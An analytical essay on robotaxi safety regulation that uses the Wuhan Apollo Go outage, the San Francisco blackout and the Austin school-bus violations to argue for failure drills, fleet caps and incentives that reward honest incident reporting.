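Waymo has the best published record. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same places. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. In late 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

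Waymo says it has since driven more than 200 million miles, but it still can't prove much from deaths alone. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human average that RAND used. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

No comparable study appears to cover Pony.ai, WeRide or Apollo Go. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million km (about 150 million miles) without a driver by mid-2026, which is enough for Baidu to make a serious comparison of injuries. In November its chief executive, Robin Li, said the service's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). To check that ratio, an auditor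 would need to know which kinds of crash Baidu counted, which human drivers it used for comparison, and the roads and hours its cars drove.

Even if Li is right about crashes, neither that figure nor Waymo's average would help predict a fleet outage like Wuhan's, where police reported no injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that set the company's record on serious injuries alongside disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

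### Faults that a whole fleet shares

The rule of three applies to miles when each mile is an independent chance of failure. A car that misjudges a cyclist on one street doesn't make another car misjudge one elsewhere. But in a common-cause failure, many cars stop together because a server or mobile network fails, a software update is faulty, or a control room has too few staff.

Pilot data can reveal a fault in a system shared by the whole fleet only if the pilot runs for enough days. If the system has a 1% chance of failing on any day, the chance of 300 days without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An authority therefore needs about 300 days without a failure to rule out a 1% daily chance with about 95% confidence, whether the company runs ten cars or a thousand. To rule out a rate of one outage a year, it needs about three years without one.

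The table assumes that each car drives 125 miles a day and that an outage stops every car.

| | 10 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time to drive 1.5 million miles | 1,200 days | 12 days |
| Time to collect 300 clean days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Cars stopped by one full outage | 10 | 1,000 |

A company can reach a mileage threshold in under two weeks by adding cars, but adding cars doesn't make days of testing accumulate any faster. Meanwhile, the harm from a single outage has grown a hundredfold.

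Apollo Go's driverless service in Wuhan ran for about 1,330 days before the outage. Even if no fleet-wide stop had occurred in that time, the record would have ruled out only outages more frequent than one in about 440 days, or roughly 15 months.

### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped where they were, some on the second and third ring roads. In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said the fault had affected at least 100 cars. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that some cars stopped in the fast lane and that witnesses saw at least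 three accidents.

A passenger named Lu Guanggu was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped abruptly. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the app still showed the trip as active and nobody answered Lu's calls. After about 30 minutes, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could have opened the door, but traffic was passing too close. A 20-minute trip took him nearly two hours.

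Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that a 26-year-old livestreamer needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, and the staff asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive it to a safe place. FintecDaily reported that another passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person, who told him to get out and offered a refund. The button evidently worked for some people and not for others, as one would expect if a few staff were answering a lot of calls.

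Customer service staff may not have known what was happening. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that one representative denied knowing of any widespread malfunction and asked for a vehicle number. That procedure suits a single breakdown, but when 100 cars break down, each passenger has to report the same fault separately.

### What has come out about the cause

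On 1 April the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, pending an investigation. The next day an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September Baidu had not disclosed the trigger or its fixes, according to FintecDaily, although riders in some outer districts had been able to book cars again since August. The authorities do not appear to have published any findings yet.

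The best explanation so far is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网科技 stated in July, without giving a source, that the lost link had triggered the "minimal-risk" response, which a car uses when its system determines that it can't safely continue. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could evidently still move, which fits this account.

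It is still unclear what cut the link. A mobile operator's fault, a crashed server or a faulty update could each have done it, and each needs a different remedy. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 100 cars were Apollo Go's whole fleet on the road that evening or only part of it. If only some of the cars on the road stopped, that would suggest a cause specific to them, such as a shared server or software version.

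The cars' response to losing the link was a fault in itself, whatever cut the link. Zhu thought they should have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic. A June draft of China's mandatory standard required a car's own systems to handle lost communication, for example by stopping safely, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. According to CCTV's announcement, the final standard covers when a car must start a minimal-risk response and how it must carry it out, but the announcement doesn't mention lost communication. Anyone relying on the standard should check whether the final text kept the draft's requirement and whether it allows a car to stop in a live lane, since stopping there is arguably safe for the car itself.

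### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars blocked streets, with some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that choice. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in so fast that a backlog built up and responses slowed, according to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo told the fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities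 Dive (2025).

A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, less than half of what the staff can handle. In a blackout each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only 200 cars moving, because those alone make 1,200 requests an hour. The other 800 stand still, each waiting about 40 minutes for an answer.

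Waymo (2023) had already listed "multiple broken traffic lights" at major San Francisco intersections among the lessons of the previous winter. Its software would have learned from that experience how to cross one dark junction, but the experience would not have shown what happens to the control room when hundreds of cars reach dark junctions together. Some stopped cars also blocked other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggested that such blockages are hard to clear if remote staff treat each car as independent.

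Autonomous Vehicle International reported that after the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests to staff. It may also remove a human check when traffic is most chaotic, so a regulator would want to see how often staff had corrected the cars' choices.

Other shared causes have stopped Waymo's cars since then. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of them got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The company reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November, then paused service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record described two cars that got into trouble on flooded streets that day. Reducing the fleet early is a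 sensible precaution when a storm is forecast, but it can't be done for an unforeseen event such as a substation fire.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past. The school district had counted 19 cases by late November. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall in December, but the district kept recording violations after the update.

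The whole fleet also shared this fault, since every car ran much the same software, but each car made the mistake only when it met a bus, so the fault didn't stop them all at once. As with the incidents in freeway construction zones, California's routine company reports would not have included these events unless a police officer issued a notice. The Austin cases came to light because someone else had a camera pointing at the car.

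Test miles may not reveal the fault either. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, a company that drives 50,000 miles has 25 encounters. Software that gets one encounter in 20 wrong has a 28% chance of handling all 25 correctly. A company with 20 test cars could also drive the 50,000 miles in 20 days in July, when schools are closed, and meet hardly any buses.

On a closed course, an operator could drive past a real bus every four minutes and make 60 passes in an afternoon. If the car stopped correctly every time, the operator could use the rule of three to exclude an error rate above 5% with about 95% confidence. The operator should vary the light, the lane and how much of the bus other vehicles hide, because 60 identical passes are close to a single test. It should repeat the tests after each major software release, since the Austin violations continued after an update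 meant to stop them.

### Data and tests that might have caught them earlier

| Case | Data that might have shown the fault | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan outage | Moments when many cars dropped out of the city's live feed together | Cutting the connection to a group of cars |
| San Francisco power cut | Requests for remote help per car, and the time staff took to answer | Sending the control room a flood of simulated requests |
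| School buses | Footage from bus cameras, and police notices | Repeated passes of a real bus on a closed course |

The case for the live feed in Wuhan is only moderately strong. If the link had failed for a few seconds on earlier days, the feed would probably have had simultaneous gaps in many cars' data, and software could search for those gaps in minutes. But the large failure may have been the first, in which case the feed would have shown nothing beforehand.

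The California DMV's routine reports don't include requests for remote help. If they did, an official could have seen how close the control room was to its limit on an ordinary busy evening. The company would still have had to simulate a blackout to estimate how many more requests one would bring. A cap on remote load should use the blackout figure, which is 200 cars in the made-up example above.

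### Running a failure drill

In a failure drill, an operator switches off part of its own system and measures what happens. None of the permit rules described so far appears to require a drill with several cars at once. The independent tests under China's new standard don't fill this gap, because testing a single car doesn't show whether a company can rescue 100 cars.

A drill could begin with ten cars on a quiet road at night, each with a safety driver. The operator cuts their connection without warning the control room. Observers then record how many cars stop outside the traffic lanes, how long staff playing passengers wait for a human voice, and how long it takes to clear the last car. The authority should choose the date and the streets, because a company could pick wide roads with empty parking bays.

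The operator should also test partial failures. A connection that drops every few seconds or delivers old data may be harder for a car to handle than a complete loss of connection. Staff should also practice noticing a bad software update and restoring the old version. Planned exercises will miss some causes nobody has thought of, but they still test the response, which is much the same for many causes because the cars have to get out of the way and someone has to talk to the passengers.

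Drills quickly measure how bad an outage would be, but not how often outages happen. Testing ten cars on each of six nights produces 60 stops, whereas waiting for real outages could take years. If the cars leave the traffic lane in all 60 stops, the authority can be fairly confident that no more than 5% of cars would block a lane in a real outage. That figure holds only if the nights differ in place and weather.

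### Whether growth itself finds faults

Companies can argue that only a large fleet will meet the rarest situations, and for some faults this is correct. If a fault appears once every 10 million km, 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day have a 95% chance of meeting it within 150 days. A fleet of 50 cars would need more than eight years to reach the same chance. The Apollo Go car that fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in 2025, which Reuters mentioned in its report on Wuhan, may have met such a situation.

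The argument fails for more frequent faults. A fault that appears once every 10,000 km would show up in the 50-car fleet about once a day, so the company would very probably find it within three days. With 1,000 cars, the company would find it within hours, but would then have about 20 incidents a day until engineers fixed it. If the repair took two weeks and the cars stayed on the road, the large fleet would have about 280 incidents and the small one about 14. The company can get most of the benefit of a small fleet by giving each new release to 50 cars first.

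Adding cars doesn't make faults in shared systems appear sooner, except for faults that appear only under load, such as when a server or control room gets more requests than it can handle. Simulated requests can also reveal these faults, without blocking any streets.

If Waymo's injury figures are right, limiting its fleet also puts some people at higher risk of serious injury, because they ride with human drivers when too few robotaxis are available. That is a good argument for letting Waymo's fleet grow, but it doesn't apply to an operator that has published no comparison with human drivers. Companies also have financial reasons to describe growth as a way to learn, whether or not they learn much from it.

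An authority can set separate conditions for ordinary crashes and outages. For crashes, it can require enough clean miles for the size of the next fleet. For outages, it can limit the fleet to the number of cars that the company could clear from the roads in time. If 40 recovery workers can each clear three cars an hour and the deadline is one hour, the limit is 120 cars, unless there is evidence that stopped cars leave the traffic lane.

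Drills can raise that limit. After 20 clean stops, the authority can assume that at most 15% of the fleet would block a lane, so 120 recoveries are enough for a fleet of 800. After 60 clean stops, that share falls to 5% and the limit rises to 2,400. A company that wanted a larger fleet would have a commercial reason to run more drills and to make cars that can park themselves when the connection fails.

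## Responding to a failure without discouraging reports

Some failures will get past every test, and the authority will then have to respond. Other operators will watch the response closely to see what consequences they could face for reporting honestly.

The authority can warn the company, ask it for information, limit part of its service, suspend all of it, or freeze new permits for every company. The table estimates what each response costs a company with 1,000 cars that each earn Shenzhen's record RMB 394 a day. It uses the disclosure model, in which reporting pays if the chance of discovery is at least *D*/(*D* + *F*), and again assumes a penalty *F* of RMB 10 million for hiding an incident.

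| Response | Cost to the company (*D*, RMB million) | Lowest chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for information | 0.5 | 5% |
| Limit that removes a tenth of fares for 90 days | 3.5 | 26% |
| 90-day freeze on new cars for all companies | 13 | 57% |
| 90-day suspension of the company | 35 | 78% |
| Suspension of the company and a freeze on all | 48 | 83% |

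The first two costs are guesses. For the freeze, I assumed the company had planned to add eight cars a day, about the pace Pony.ai needed to meet its 2026 target. The company loses the fares of eight cars on the first day, 16 on the second and so on, for a total of 32,760 car-days of fares.

A mild response lets companies report failures without a heavy penalty, but a company that gets only a warning letter after each failure has little reason to fix anything. An authority also can't leave dangerous cars on the road as a reward for reporting them. It can stop the cars for as long as the danger lasts, whoever reported it, and reserve fines and long suspensions for companies that hid an incident or didn't repair the fault. A company that reports honestly still loses fares while its cars are stopped, so the authority should announce at the start which test the cars must pass to return to the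 road.

Requests for information take little effort, but they can discourage companies from giving details. If officials question only the incidents that companies describe fully, companies will learn to write less. Officials can avoid this by also asking about a random sample of the shortest reports.

### California's limit on Waymo

The California DMV can restrict part of a company's service, which gives it an option between a warning and a suspension. In August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated recent incidents, and Cruise agreed.

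The DMV banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after Bay Area incidents involving construction zones and highway traffic control, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. If it had applied only to the deployment permit, Waymo might have been able to keep driving on freeways without passengers.

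The limit will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It had used them in five of its 13 areas, including three outside California (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). The wider pause suggests that Waymo thought the fault could appear anywhere it used its software.

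The ban is broader than the fault, since most stretches of freeway have no roadworks on a given day. But roadworks move every night, so the DMV would struggle to check whether a car had avoided them all, whereas anyone can notice a Waymo car on a freeway. Waymo could also still drive on city streets, so the ban probably hurt it much less than a suspension would have.

What other operators learn from the ban depends on how the DMV found out about the incidents. If Waymo reported them, operators will see that reporting can lead to a ban, whereas if police or other drivers did, they will see that staying silent would not have helped Waymo. The DMV could make this clear by stating the source of its information whenever it limits a permit, and could encourage reporting by lifting limits sooner for companies that came forward.

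### China's freeze of 2024

Chinese authorities have twice withheld permits from all companies after trouble with one. In late 2024 they froze approvals to calm the public after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, and resumed them in early 2025, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The pause lasted nearly half a year and delayed plans for self-driving shuttle routes in big cities, according to the digest of Zhai's article.

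No operator could have shortened that freeze by reporting more crashes, because crashes had not caused it. Companies could learn from it that public attention stops permits. A government may reasonably slow the rollout of robotaxis to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but it should announce the slowdown as an employment policy. Otherwise, operators will treat every news story as a threat to their permits.

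### China's freeze of 2026

The second freeze followed the Wuhan outage. On 14 April 2026, departments of the industry, public security and transport ministries met to start a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and rectification, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Local authorities had to assess their pilots in light of recent incidents and correct the main problems. They also had to supervise testing from start to finish and strengthen their emergency response, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

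The ministries planned to assess the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels. They also planned rules on liability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). These accounts of the meeting don't mention any test that companies had to pass, such as one for coping with a lost connection, or any protection for a company that voluntarily reported a fault.

The freeze is less well documented. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities. Reuters could not verify this, and the ministries did not respond to its questions. Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally.

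Both companies' fleets also kept growing. By 24 May, Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis, about 250 more than two months earlier, according to the digest of Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). WeRide added about 200 in China between late March and the end of April. They may have used permits from before the freeze, or counted cars that were not yet on the road. Pony.ai then added roughly eight cars a day until the end of September, up from about four. The restart may have caused this increase, or the company may have already planned to build more cars in the summer.

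### The restart

The review ended in late June, and permitting resumed city by city, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The driving-software company Momenta received one of the first permits, in Shenzhen. According to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026), that permit covers only road tests, and each city still had to complete its own safety evaluation before approving new tests.

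Shenzhen loosened its own rules without waiting for the review. On 25 May, during the freeze, it passed the first major revision of its self-driving law, which took effect on 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). The revision lowered barriers to entry and prepared to open the whole city to robotaxis. The city may have had good technical reasons, but the freeze evidently did not make it less eager for growth.

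Baidu's Wuhan service came back slowly and only in part:

- **Early July:** Residents filmed Apollo Go cars on the streets again, some with safety drivers, according to The Star. On 9 July most of the fleet was still standing under covers in remote car parks, 凤凰网科技 reported.
- **August:** FintecDaily reported that users completed trips in the economic development zone, one of three outer districts where bookings had reopened, while users in Caidian waited a long time without any car accepting their order. It is unclear whether the passengers paid, since officials were still planning a phased return to paid rides in November.

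On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its terms of service, which now list network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept when they book, according to FintecDaily. Baidu was therefore asking passengers to accept the risk of a network failure without telling them what had caused the one in March.

Later approvals elsewhere were broader. XPeng's October permit covers all of Guangzhou, although the company is starting with passengers who have invitation codes and plans to widen its service area gradually. According to Monika, XPeng will use the trial to measure how busy the cars are, how efficiently it dispatches them, what the service costs and how well it manages the fleet. None of these is a safety measure, and the announcement mentions no safety condition. Guangzhou may have set conditions in the permit itself, so an auditor should ask to see it and check whether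 XPeng had to show what its cars do when many of them lose their connection at once.

### What companies learn from a freeze on everyone

The argument for a general freeze is strongest in the first weeks after a failure. In April nobody outside Baidu knew what had cut the link to the cars, and every operator's driverless fleet depends on some connection to a control room. A freeze on new permits lets existing services continue, so it gives regulators time to investigate with fairly little disruption.

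It also gives companies a reason to care about their rivals' safety. On the day Bloomberg reported the freeze, Baidu's shares fell by up to 3.9% in Hong Kong and those of Pony.ai and WeRide by about 2%, so investors expected Baidu's outage to hurt all three companies. Operators might therefore share fixes, agree on minimum standards or privately press a careless competitor to improve.

However, they have much less reason to inform the authority. Suppose one operator's staff notice that a rival's cars keep stopping at the same junction. If the authority would suspend only the rival, reporting the problem could win the operator new customers. If it would freeze everyone's permits, reporting would cost the operator about RMB 13 million in the example above. The threat of a general freeze therefore encourages companies to help prevent failures but discourages them from reporting the ones that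 happen.

Host cities face the same problem. In April the ministries asked them to review their own pilots, and a city that found a serious fault risked delaying its permits and trip targets. A city can also be tempted to play down a small incident. In Zhuzhou, a Hellobike robotaxi failed to stop immediately after a collision in November 2025, according to FintecDaily. The service continued, and in December one of its cars hit two people. There is no evidence that the city played down the first collision, but limiting the fleet promptly in November might have exposed the fault.

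WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued against blanket crackdowns and for safety rules like those in aviation, Caixin reported. He has an obvious interest in avoiding such crackdowns, but the response to the Boeing 737 MAX supports his argument. Regulators around the world grounded the plane in 2019 after two crashes, while Airbus aircraft kept flying.

An authority that still wants a general freeze could let each company resume adding cars as soon as it passes a drill in which officials cut the connection to ten of its cars. Careful operators would then lose a few weeks instead of nearly three months, and would have less to fear from reporting a fault, whether their own or a rival's.

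### Making concealment trigger repayment

Cities that pay subsidies have another option, because they can take the money back. If a city reclaims an amount *R* from a company that hid an incident, silence costs *p* × (*D* + *F* + *R*) on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery. Reporting still costs *D*, so it pays when

*p* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *F* + *R*)

For the 90-day suspension in the first table, the threshold falls as the repayment grows:

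| Subsidy the city can reclaim | Lowest chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| RMB 3 million (E-Town's maximum mileage payment for a year) | 73% |
| RMB 50 million (Guangzhou's maximum reward for 1,000 cars) | 37% |
| RMB 130 million | 20% |

The timing of the subsidy matters as much as its size. The threshold is 89% while a company is still waiting for Guangzhou's RMB 50 million and could lose it through a suspension. The threshold falls to 37% once the city has paid and can reclaim the money only for concealment. A repayment clause that applied to any crash, reported or not, would raise the threshold back to 89%.

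E-Town's rule can discourage reporting because a company loses its mileage payment for having a major accident, even if it reports the accident at once. The zone could instead withhold the payment only from companies that fail to report an accident. It could still suspend a dangerous operator under its permit rules.

A 2004 State Council regulation already lets Chinese authorities reclaim public funds that a company obtained by fraud and fine it 10% to 50% of the amount. This might cover a company that hid a major accident to qualify for E-Town's payment. But a company that collected Guangzhou's reward honestly and hid a crash a year later did not obtain the reward by fraud, so the city would need an explicit clause in its payment agreement to reclaim the money. In California, where no authority is known to pay operators per car, the state could ask for a deposit of about $7 million (RMB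 50 million) that a company forfeits only if it conceals something.

Repayment has three difficulties. The first is honest error, since companies disagree about what they have to report. If every omission carried a heavy penalty, they would report everything, and officials would have to search through it all. The clause should therefore apply only if the company knew of the incident and did not report it or correct its report within a set time. It should also depend on what the company knew rather than what the person who signed the form knew. At Cruise, the paralegal who drafted the federal report did not know what many colleagues knew.

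Second, the city may be unable to recover the money. If it has an even chance of recovering RMB 50 million from a struggling company, the threshold rises from 37% to 50%. The city can hold half of each reward in a separate account for two years, but this delays support for companies that need cash for testing.

Third, a company that has already hidden something has no reason to confess. In the example, confessing costs it RMB 95 million for certain, while waiting costs the same only if officials find out. A discount for confessing late would help. If the company paid the usual RMB 35 million plus a late fee of RMB 5 million, it would do better to confess whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 42%. Shanghai's draft rules offer a basis for such a discount because they treat a late crash report less harshly than a concealed one.

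XPeng plans to supply the technology and platform while local partners run the cars, which raises a further question about whom to charge. If the partner receives the subsidy and XPeng holds the driving data, a clause that binds only the partner leaves out the company most likely to know why a car failed. The city should require both companies to sign the clause.

### Paying for checks instead of distance

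A city can also check a company's reports before paying it for the distance its cars have driven. E-Town accepts claims in July and August for the previous year's driving, so it has at least six months to compare the reports with videos and police records. The main objection is that small companies would wait longer for their money if the audit ran late. E-Town could prevent this by paying automatically after a deadline and recovering the money if the audit later found a problem.

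Paying per report is riskier. A company that earns RMB 10,000 for each near miss it reports could file trivial ones, or even drive less carefully. A fixed payment to any company whose records pass the audit avoids this problem, because the amount is the same however many near misses the company had. Paying for reports also does little for serious incidents, since a bonus of RMB 3 million lowers the threshold only from 37% to 34%.

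Drills are the cheapest measure on this list. If an operator tests ten cars on each of six nights, pays ten safety drivers and 20 observers RMB 300 each per night, and gives up a full day's fares on each car tested, the series costs about RMB 78,000. E-Town's maximum mileage payment to one company would cover 38 such series. The authority should pay only for drills whose date and place it chose.

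### Separating the office that pays from the office that checks

In E-Town, one office both receives the data and proposes the payments. An official there who uncovered a concealed crash would have to reclaim money the office had proposed, and perhaps explain why it had missed the problem. A city could instead require a safety office, such as the traffic police, to certify a company's reports before the funding office pays it.

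Some places have parts of this separation. The California DMV has no known robotaxi subsidy to defend, and Chongqing does not let testing institutes review vehicles they tested for the company.

Separate offices may still answer to the same mayor, who wants the pilot to deliver trips. Moving the safety check to another level of government would help more. In September 2026 an industry ministry official announced plans for a national safety management platform and a standard for exchanging data on safety events, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：将持续开展智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点* (2026). The ministry also promotes the industry, but it doesn't have to meet any one city's target, and it could notice if one city reported far fewer incidents per kilometre than the others.

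### Protecting reports of near misses

Near misses are the easiest incidents for companies to leave out of their reports, and the ones authorities could use earliest. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish anyone, has collected reports of aviation mistakes and close calls for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation generally avoids a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

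A robotaxi version could protect the first report of a fault that hurt nobody, such as a car entering a closed lane or a group of cars losing their connection for a few seconds. The authority would not count the event against the company's clean record or use it to delay a permit. This would bring *D* close to zero for the events that best predict larger failures. If Apollo Go's cars had briefly lost their connection before 31 March, a protected report could have prompted a drill.

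China has parts of such a system. The national pilot guide requires reports of near misses, and Longhua has proposed leniency after minor crashes if the company has corrected the problem. But a duty to report is likely to work poorly without protection for those who report, because officials have few ways to discover an unreported near miss.

Aviation's anonymous reporting would be hard to copy. Thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but a Chinese city may have only three robotaxi operators, and people could easily guess which one had a control room fail on a particular night. The authority would have to promise freedom from penalties instead, and could extend that promise to remote staff and safety drivers who report directly. Protecting these employees would also raise *p* for incidents that managers would rather keep quiet.

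A company might report a fault to avoid a penalty and then not repair it, so the protection should end once the company has had time to make the repair. Under that rule, Waymo could have reported the first school bus violations in Austin without a penalty, but not the ones that continued after its software update. The authority should also publish a short description of each fault, without the company's name if necessary, so that other operators can check their own cars for it.
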